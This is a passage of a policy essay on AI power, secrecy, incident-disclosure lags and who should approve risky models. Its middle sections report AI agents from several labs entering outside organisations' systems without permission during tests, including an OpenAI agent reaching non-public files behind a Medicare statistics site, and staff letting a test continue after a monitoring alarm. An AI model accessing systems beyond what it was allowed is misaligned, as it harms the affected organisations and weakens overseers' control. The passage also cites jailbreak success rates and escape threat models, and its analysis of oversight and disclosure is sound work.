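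Officials are better placed to try the first, and executives the second, because their labs train the models that governments and other companies use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled 88 percent of business use of language models through direct software connections, so one hidden loyalty could spread widely. Either group could try the third. An official and an executive could also work together, and then neither would check the other.

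O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe how AI could weaken the checks on a president without a coup. AI agents that replace civil servants would by default obey the president, keep secrets, and act faster than a court can issue an order. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, but an AI agent designed to protect government secrets would not have. O'Keefe and colleagues do not oppose AI in government, and they accept that an elected president should be able to carry out a programme. They ask whether designers could build agents that comply with court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress.

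*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who predicts one must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and his co-authors explain this by arguing that machines would replace the people who do the correcting. The main disagreement is over how completely and how soon that could happen. Labs still depend on power stations, chip factories and human staff, and no army can yet do without soldiers.

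*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A ruler cannot imprison or frighten an AI agent, so its loyalty is "no loyalty at all", and workers who lose their jobs to AI may turn against the regime. These risks give a would-be dictator good reason to hesitate, but dictators have misjudged their helpers before, so they may not stop one. If AI agents escaped their owner's control during a coup, everyone else would be little safer.

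Other critics expect rivals to match any new system within months, so nobody would have exclusive access for long. But a coup may take only days, and cheap copies would also help smaller groups of plotters.

Perhaps the most obvious safeguard is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. But somebody has to decide whether an order is unlawful before the AI acts on it. If the president's own lawyers decide, the safeguard will do little to restrain the president. If the lab decides, an executive gains a veto over the armed forces, which the Pentagon said it feared when it excluded Anthropic. Davidson and his co-authors would want a military system to have the capacity to refuse, but the appeals court accepted that same capacity as a security risk. Congress could settle part of this by writing the limits into law, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei would set them.

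## Allowing for what companies and governments keep secret

Executives and officials control much of the evidence outsiders use to judge them. Some of what they withhold would be dangerous to publish, and some would only embarrass them. Outsiders can seldom tell the two apart, but they can ask how likely a serious problem is to become public and how long that usually takes.

### Secrets worth keeping

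Publishing some secrets would give people new ways to do harm. A thief who copied a lab's model weights could run the model without its safeguards. A full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would also help a terrorist, and an enemy who learnt the target of a raid could prepare for it.

Publishing the date of a mistake, the damage it did and the name of the person who approved the decision is rarely dangerous. Most incident records can therefore be published in part, and a leader who withholds a whole record because part of it is dangerous is claiming more secrecy than the danger justifies. Computer security researchers follow a similar rule. Google's Project Zero team, for example, tells the owner of a flawed system at once and usually allows 90 days for repairs before telling the public. This custom is a good reason to delay telling the public, but not the victim.

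### How leaders keep secrets

Companies' main legal tool for keeping information secret is trade secret law. American law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training methods easily fit that definition, and the results of a failed safety test might too, because they could be valuable to competitors. Since 2016, a federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report suspected lawbreaking, but that immunity doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

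A lab can hide a model that nobody outside has heard of without using any legal tool. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the main cause of the intrusion at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Outsiders could not have asked about the model's safety beforehand because they didn't know it existed.

Governments can also make disclosure a crime. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment, but the official who decides may be the one who would be embarrassed. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers, because the government said that releasing it would endanger military secrets. The report became public decades later. It described engine safety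 work that the Air Force had failed to do and revealed very little about secret equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that details that now look harmless might have been sensitive when the government withheld them.

The government's plans for testing AI models are also partly secret. Trump's June order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring what new models can do, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Hiding the standards a model has to meet is harder to justify. In July the White House shared its draft standards with the labs for comment but not with the public, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

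### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies also use contracts to keep people silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Vox reported on 17 May that anyone who refused could lose shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

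Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise bound both sides.

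OpenAI withdrew the clause six days after the story came out, when keeping it would have hurt the company more than dropping it, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of good faith. The agreements are better evidence of how the company treated criticism, because it wrote them without public scrutiny.

Some former employees had signed away the right to criticise OpenAI, so until then an observer could easily have taken the rarity of such criticism as a good sign. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still prevented them from raising concerns. The following month, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had also required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right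 to make such disclosures.

### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

A disclosure lag is the time between an event and the moment somebody tells the people affected, the authorities or the public. It helps to measure three periods separately:

- **Time to notice** runs from the event until the company knows about it. It depends mostly on competence and on how hard the company looks.
- **Time to notify** runs from then until the company tells the victim. Once the company knows, a delay is its own choice.
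- **Time to publish** runs from the same moment until the public hears, and is the best measure of openness.

Between April and July 2026, agents from several labs reached outside organisations' systems without permission during tests and internal evaluations. The table gives a range where a company has named only a month:

| Incident | Time to notice | Time to notify | Time to publish | Event to public |
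|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Hugging Face found the attack itself | 1 day | 5 days through Hugging Face, 10 through OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 55 days | 29 days | 43 days, by Australia's prime minister | 98 days |
| Anthropic and three organisations (earliest case) | 85 to 114 days | 3 days, for the two it could reach | 6 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Google and three companies | 51 to 91 days | Unknown | 49 to 59 days, after a newspaper asked | 110 to 140 days |
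| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 16 days at most | Unknown |

The first row makes OpenAI look quicker than it was. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its own role to 20 July. But *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, reports that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models under test were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 56 days to tell the public. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

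OpenAI also had little choice about publishing. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and was investigating, so even an insincere company would probably have confessed at that point.

Anthropic could have stayed silent more easily, because neither it nor its victims had noticed the intrusions, as O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations* gives the dates. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found the three cases on 24 July. It told the testing firm Irregular and the organisations it could reach on 27 July, then published on 30 July. The search came late, since the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic also later reported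 a fourth case. But once it knew of the intrusions, it acted faster than OpenAI did with the Australian government.

Google and Meta offer an unusually fair comparison. Irregular ran the tests in which both companies' models misbehaved and told the affected labs in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta's case was public by 6 August. Google said nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked, and the story came out on 18 September.

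Google argued that the incident did not warrant disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped each time it realised that the systems were real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, as The Tribune reports in *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws, and the three hacked companies had not done so. Google did tell those companies and the federal authorities. Meta also played down its case, saying that its model had not escaped a secure test or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). But Meta still disclosed its case publicly, which shows that a company can consider an incident minor without keeping it secret.

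Long delays in noticing incidents need careful interpretation, because companies that search their old records will find old incidents and report long lags. Anthropic's lags of 85 to 114 days look bad mainly because it went back and checked. We can't credit xAI for being absent from the table without knowing whether it has made a similar search, since a company that never searches will have no lag to report.

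### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files behind a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the incident.

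OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so it took 55 days to notice and another 29 to tell the victim. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Anthropic warned its victims within three days, but OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs, far more than Anthropic, and the agent's work had involved several Australian government sites. Even so, OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and the details later.

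When OpenAI did write, it used an address meant for public tips, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called that unacceptable and said Altman had admitted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch here".

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models and a framework for publishing more. The Medicare breach was not among them. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) explains that staff can flag incidents, safety teams investigate them, and complex cases involving third parties go to a slower process. A journalist's summary that reached Australian officials gave six business days for publishing simple cases and 12 for those needing a little investigation. For the slower process, OpenAI promises only a first notice as soon as possible, so the incidents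 that harm outsiders have the vaguest deadline.

The new deadlines would still be a large improvement. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered several of the six cases on 25 May and the latest on 9 August, so it took between 38 and 114 days to publish them. The company warned that the reports show individual cases, not how often such cases occur. Readers can check its next reports against the deadlines.

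### What officials held back

The Australian government had its own lag. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

| Date | What officials did |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI's email arrives, and nobody reads it |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds it |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the site offline |
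| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers hear of it |
| 19 September | The minister's team tells the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI accounts for 84 of the 98 days between the breach and the announcement, and officials for the other 14. The minister, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. That reasonably excuses a few days' delay.

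The messages also contain less flattering reasons. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". The site had already been offline for three days, so an announcement could hardly have helped anyone attack it, though related services might have had similar flaws. On 19 September an aide suggested briefing Australia's AI Safety Institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

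Australians know all this because a senator asked for the documents and the government tabled them on 23 November, two months after the announcement. OpenAI has published no comparable set of internal messages about its 29 days. Anyone comparing the two on candour alone would have to credit the government for releasing evidence that embarrasses it, although it did so on request.

American officials have been slower to disclose chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that in November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers. The records ran to 11 May, so the total was 192 days old when it was released. US law generally treats export licence applications as confidential to protect companies' business information. While that is a fair reason to withhold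 a buyer's technical plans, it is a poor reason to withhold a national total, especially when officials say the country's safety depends on staying ahead of China.

Nobody has published the date when Google told federal authorities about its three intrusions. If it told them in August, officials also kept the intrusions secret for weeks.

### Reasoning from silence

When no incident has come to light, people tend to conclude either that all is well or that somebody is hiding something. The arithmetic supports a more modest conclusion. Let q be the chance, before considering the silence, that a serious incident has happened. Let s be the chance that the public would have heard of it by now. If the public has heard nothing, the chance that there was an incident is:

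q × (1 − s) ÷ [q × (1 − s) + (1 − q)]

Suppose q, the probability that an incident has occurred before accounting for the absence of reports, is 30 percent (all figures here are invented). If 90 percent of such incidents would become public, the absence of reports lowers that probability to 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4 percent. If only 20 percent would become public, the probability falls only to 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26 percent, so the observer has learnt very little.

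How much the absence of reported incidents should reassure us depends on s, the chance that an incident becomes public. This is the chance that somebody notices the incident multiplied by the chance that whoever notices it tells the public. If those chances are 25 percent and 80 percent, s is 20 percent. Forcing companies to publish everything they notice raises s only to 25 percent, and if they report nothing, there is still a 24 percent chance of a hidden incident. If they instead search their records well enough to notice 90 percent of incidents, and the chance of disclosure stays at 80 percent, s rises to 72 percent and the chance of a hidden incident falls to 11 percent.

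The summer's events suggest that the weak point was indeed noticing break-ins. By June, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already entered other organisations' systems, but no break-ins were known, and an outsider could have taken that as a sign that the labs had their agents under control. The cases at several companies came to light because one alert victim, Hugging Face, went public. OpenAI recognised the attack only after that. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular also alerted Google after it.

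A lack of reported incidents from recent weeks is especially weak evidence that none happened. The Medicare breach took 98 days to become public, and Google's cases took at least 110. With delays that long, an incident in October would still be secret in early December.

For a classified programme, s, the chance that a problem would have become public, might be 5 percent. Hearing of no problems would then lower a 30 percent suspicion only to 29 percent. Anyone who judges the military use of AI by the lack of known disasters is therefore relying on weak evidence. When James Clapper misled the Senate in 2013, those who knew were not free to say so, and the same secrecy rules would cover a classified AI failure today.

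Silence alone can never raise suspicion above its starting point, but refusing to answer a direct question can, if innocent people would usually answer it. Suppose that 60 percent of companies with nothing to hide would say how many incidents they had recorded, but only 10 percent of those with a serious incident would. A refusal then raises the chance of a serious incident from 30 percent to 49 percent. But if law or custom stops both kinds of company from answering, a refusal isn't evidence either way. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face attack in July. The FBI declines to comment on most such matters, though.

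### Letting someone look

**Confidential reports to a regulator** let authorities act without alerting attackers or competitors. California gives large labs 15 days to report a critical incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the state's categories of critical incident require death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but officials must publish anonymous summaries every year from 2027. In the EU, the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. All these deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long it takes to notice one.

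There is still no general federal duty to report AI incidents. A draft bill released in June would fine large developers up to $1 million a day for breaking rules that include reporting critical incidents to federal regulators, while a Senate bill introduced in July would only create a voluntary reporting system. In November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was reworking another bill to expand incident reporting. The Accord does not make up for the lack of a federal duty, because the controls Mascellino describes include reports to a board committee but no duty to tell the public.

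Voluntary reports can work when people have little to fear from making them. Since 1976 American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI lab has more to fear than a pilot, because removing its name does little to hide its identity when only five or six companies could have had the incident.

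A regulator who receives a company's secret may come to share the company's interest in keeping it. Australian officials were trying to control the announcement within a week of reading OpenAI's email. A reporting law should therefore set a deadline for telling the public, which can be extended only if an independent person agrees.

**Inspectors with security clearance** can read what the public can't. After the Snowden leak, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body whose members have clearance, examined the secret collection of Americans' phone records. In January 2014 it reported publicly that the programme lacked a proper legal basis and that it could identify no terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. A similar board could review classified uses of AI. But the phone programme had run for years before the leak, and clearance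 doesn't protect inspectors from the leader they inspect. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it too small to take most official actions.

The least demanding remedy is to publish that a record exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that classification should cover a record's content but never its existence, and that anyone who withholds part of a record should say why and for how long. An entry in August could have read: "An internal model entered a foreign government's system without permission in June. No personal data is known to be affected. Details are withheld until the owner repairs the flaw." This entry would have told attackers very little, but it would have given Australia a reason to ask which government was affected.

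An incomplete list is also riskier for a leader than silence. A company that has said nothing can later claim that it was still checking its facts. But if a company publishes a list that leaves out an incident, a single leaked email can show that the list was false, and so could auditors who compare it with internal logs.

Sometimes even the existence of a record is sensitive. Since the 1970s, American agencies have been able to answer some requests for documents by refusing to confirm or deny that any exist, which is known as a Glomar response. An entry about an AI error during a raid, for example, could reveal that the raid took place. Publishing only totals avoids much of this problem. American technology companies are already allowed to publish how many secret surveillance orders they receive, in broad ranges and after a delay, and the Pentagon could report serious AI failures the same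 way.

### Protecting people who speak

Employees can shorten a lag when they have noticed something their leaders would rather not publish. The law protects them unevenly:

| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Regulators, Congress or managers | Pending |
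| Transparency in Frontier AI Act (California) | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues | In force since January |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Current and former workers, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities, and in some cases the public | Covers the AI Act since August |

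Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a formal vote in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also stop companies from making staff sign away their rights, which would make agreements like those OpenAI used unenforceable. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again. For now, employees of listed companies, including Anthropic since November, have federal protection when they report fraud against shareholders, but may not have it when they report a danger to anyone else.

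California's law is narrower than it looks. It counts harm as "catastrophic" only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer outside the risk team who finds a problem has to rely on the state's older law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The European directive covers more people and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, but most of the people who get the first look at a frontier model work in California.

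Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. California's law helps a little, because once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove it would have dismissed her anyway.

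A whistleblower could not have revealed Anthropic's incidents much sooner, since the company found them only six days before it published them. At Google, people knew about the intrusions for at least seven weeks before the newspaper story, so one of them could have told the public earlier. But neither the Californian law nor the federal bill would protect an employee for going to the press, and Google says it told the federal authorities itself. At OpenAI, some staff saw warning signs in May and June, but those on call in June thought the test could continue, so they were unlikely to blow the whistle.

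Government employees who see a classified failure have the fewest options. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants but not the staff of the main intelligence agencies, who have separate and weaker protections. Government employees can take a classified concern to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, which must also keep it secret. They can go to prison for telling a newspaper, while a researcher who criticises a lab usually risks losing a job or shares, or being sued.

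## Comparing the two and dividing the decision between them

### Who should approve a model rated Critical?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model Astra "Critical", the highest cyber-risk level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had therefore written the scale, run the tests, rated the danger and approved its own protections. In August it had said that it would work with government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model, but testers do not decide whether a model is released.

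Suppose the public had to let either Sam Altman or Donald Trump, each with his usual advisers, decide whether to approve a general release. In the table below, evidence is strong if outsiders can check it and it bears directly on this decision. It is weak if it supports a conclusion but could easily have another explanation, and missing if outsiders have almost nothing to examine.

| Criterion | Altman and OpenAI | Trump and his officials |
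|---|---|---|
| Competence | Strong, in favour: OpenAI's testing turned up flaws that nobody had known about | Missing: the National Security Agency may be more capable, but outsiders can't judge its tests |
| Honesty | Weak, against: former colleagues testified that Altman had misled people, which he denies; none of it concerns Astra | Weak, against: the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic fitted its own emails badly, though an appeals court upheld one designation |
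| Record of keeping promises | Weak, mixed: OpenAI has paused training, but its pledge on computing power is unproven and its pledge on evaluators unmet | Weak, mixed: the 2025 action plan was only a day late, but policy on new models shifted in June and apparently again in September |
| Interests | Strong, against: OpenAI earns money from a release, and outsiders bear most of the harm | Weak, mixed: officials would share the blame for an attack, but they want to beat China and could hand out favours |
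| Exposure to checks | Weak, in favour: directors, courts and officials can intervene, but the board's safety committee won't disclose whether it ever has | Weak, against: companies can sue, but judges usually defer on national security |
| Openness | Weak, in favour: OpenAI published its rating and some results, but chose which | Strong, against: officials finished their testing framework in August without publishing it |

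OpenAI's competence at measuring the danger is fairly easy to establish. Its model Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the test material had leaked into Astra's training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real.

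The evidence about safeguards is harder to use. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915²⁰), not counting OpenAI's other filters and account checks. Engineers can measure how often the filters fail, but knowing the model best doesn't give OpenAI a special claim to decide how many failures hospitals and banks should have to live with.

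In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Its September announcement didn't include the date it set that standard, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI kept its promise with Astra.

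Altman comes out slightly ahead, mostly because the government has shown outsiders so little, but a slight lead is not enough. If a wrong approval would do 19 times as much harm as a right one would do good (an invented ratio), the approver has to be at least 95 percent likely to honour the trust. Few people who had read the table would put either man's likelihood that high.

Letting someone make a smaller decision requires less trust. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first. If limiting the release to those testers prevented 90 percent of the possible loss, the threshold would fall from 95 to about 66 percent. Someone who put their trust in Altman at 75 percent could then let him approve that stage but not the rest of the release.

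### The entries that would change the answer

The government could quickly become more trustworthy than OpenAI. Two of its worst entries would improve at once if officials published their criteria, their decisions and enough test results for others to check, and officials don't depend on the model's sales. Altman's worst entry is much harder to change, because OpenAI would still need revenue whatever it published. A law making the company pay for the damage its models cause would help, as would giving the decision to people who own no shares.

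More testimony about Altman's honesty would matter less than the attention it gets might suggest. If outsiders can rerun the safety tests, they have little need to rely on his word, and if they can't, even a modest doubt about his honesty is a good reason to withhold approval. The same reasoning applies to an official who cites classified evidence.

### A military decision

The ranking can reverse when the decision changes. Suppose we must choose whether Dario Amodei or Trump decides if the armed forces may use Claude to propose targets in a war, with an officer approving each strike.

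| Criterion | Amodei and Anthropic | Trump and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Strong, against: Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude | Weak, in favour: commanders know the targets and the alternatives |
| Honesty | Weak, in favour: Anthropic disclosed its limits in advance | Weak, against: as in the Astra case |
| Record of keeping promises | Strong, in favour, but only for the two limits it accepted losses to keep | Missing: secrecy hides most of the record |
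| Interests | Weak, mixed: a contract brings revenue and a refusal brings publicity | Weak, mixed: a president wants to win the war, and also to hide mistakes |
| Exposure to checks | Strong, against: voters and Congress cannot remove Amodei for weakening an army | Weak, in favour: they can remove a president, though slowly |
| Openness | Weak, in favour: Anthropic publishes its models' general test results | Missing |

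Amodei wins more rows than Trump, but the rows don't count equally. Competence and exposure to checks should probably decide this case. A supplier that can't see the battlefield is badly placed to approve individual uses, and citizens can't hold it responsible for a lost war. The president therefore ranks ahead, though the evidence is thin.

Small changes to the question would put the ranking in doubt again. If no officer approved the strikes, the decision would depend much more on how often Claude makes mistakes, which Anthropic knows better. If the target were a database of Americans' messages, the president would be watching the voters who are supposed to check him. Congress would then be better placed than either man to decide.

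### Leaving it to the companies

In 2023 Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said he would rather have an agreement among the key companies than early regulation, which he thought always came out too restrictive (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*). The Accord is close to what he wanted. One advantage of self-policing is that companies understand their models and can tighten a rule in a day. Another is that it doesn't give officials the power to block releases, which they could also use against critics.

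Even some of the labs no longer defend self-regulation as sufficient. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. These admissions go partly against the speakers' interests because rules would limit their companies, although they would burden smaller competitors more.

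Lehane also says OpenAI has supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, but Alex Bores, the New York legislator, claims the company tried to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts. The two may be describing different drafts, and OpenAI's submissions to the legislature would show who is right.

### An agency, a standards body or an international forum

Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they disagree about who should be able to say no. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their plans by the existing regulator each man took as a model:

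| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulator | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Who decides | A federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, from the start | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Only for those who want access to the models and markets |
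| Main difficulty | Proving a danger before it causes harm | Independence from the labs that pay | Checking what happens inside data centres |

The comparison with aircraft certification makes Amodei's plan sound stricter than the version his company has offered Congress. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with several options for blocking a dangerous model. Under one, an agency could act only on listed faults, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. If a qualified evaluator with enough access cleared a model, officials could not block it based on their own assessment of the danger.

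In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

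In June, a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's models off the market. The draft would make such an order much harder to issue, which suits Anthropic but would also protect any other company from an official with a grudge. Its weak point is proof, because before a release a judge would have only forecasts and test results to go on, with no actual damage to consider, and might have to choose between rival experts within days.

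Amodei asked for more in November, including a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay could be a costly signal, and METR's staff inside the company may be able to confirm it.

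In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body whose board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Labs would share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its maker could release it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Startups and universities working below the frontier would be exempt.

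The argument for this route is that it is fast. Barbara Kellerman, who writes about leadership, quotes the author Sebastian Mallaby's view that it offers the best chance of a well-funded, expert safety team without years of waiting. Hassabis said he hoped the body would be operating "before year-end" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By mid-July the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations. But the promised speed had not appeared by late November, when federal safeguards were still largely voluntary, according to Tam's *United States*.

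Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the plan. Endorsements from companies that would pay for the body and submit to its tests don't show that the tests would be strict.

Altman's forum would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. In 2023 he wanted an authority that could inspect systems and restrict how widely companies deployed them. His newer plan seems to rely more on access as an incentive to comply. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, but outsiders see little of what happens when a lab trains a model. Other governments would also have to trust Washington not to cut off their access during an unrelated dispute.

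Some legislators want the state to have much more power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department whose approval other advanced models would need before release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department's head would presumably answer to the president, so the bill would add to presidential powers that courts and Congress already find hard to check.

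### Independent bodies and allied projects

A body that belongs to neither the labs nor the state would avoid some of these problems. One example is Rosenbacke and colleagues' outside supervisor, who could halt certain actions under a contract with the lab. Another is SB 813, a bill California's legislature passed in 2026 that would let the state designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks. Anthropic suggests that the government could stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator by rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random.

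Such experts may judge a model better than a minister would, but nobody elected them to decide how much danger the public should accept. Their authority would be more legitimate if a legislature set the acceptable risk and they judged only whether a model exceeded it. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg would object to any small group of gatekeepers, however independent. Their concern is serious, but nobody can recall a model once a company has published it for download.

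Belfield proposes a joint project for the United States, its allies and AI companies that would go further by doing the frontier training itself. It would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Partners would join because the project controlled access to the advanced chips they need.

The project would both build the models and decide whether they were safe, the same conflict of interest that OpenAI has, but on a larger scale. It would have no rival at the frontier, so few outsiders would know enough to dispute its test results. Belfield's separate proposal for an international inspectorate would partly address this. His plans also assume that frontier training will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, and he accepts that they would be much less compelling if that changed.

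### Giving the heads of labs no say

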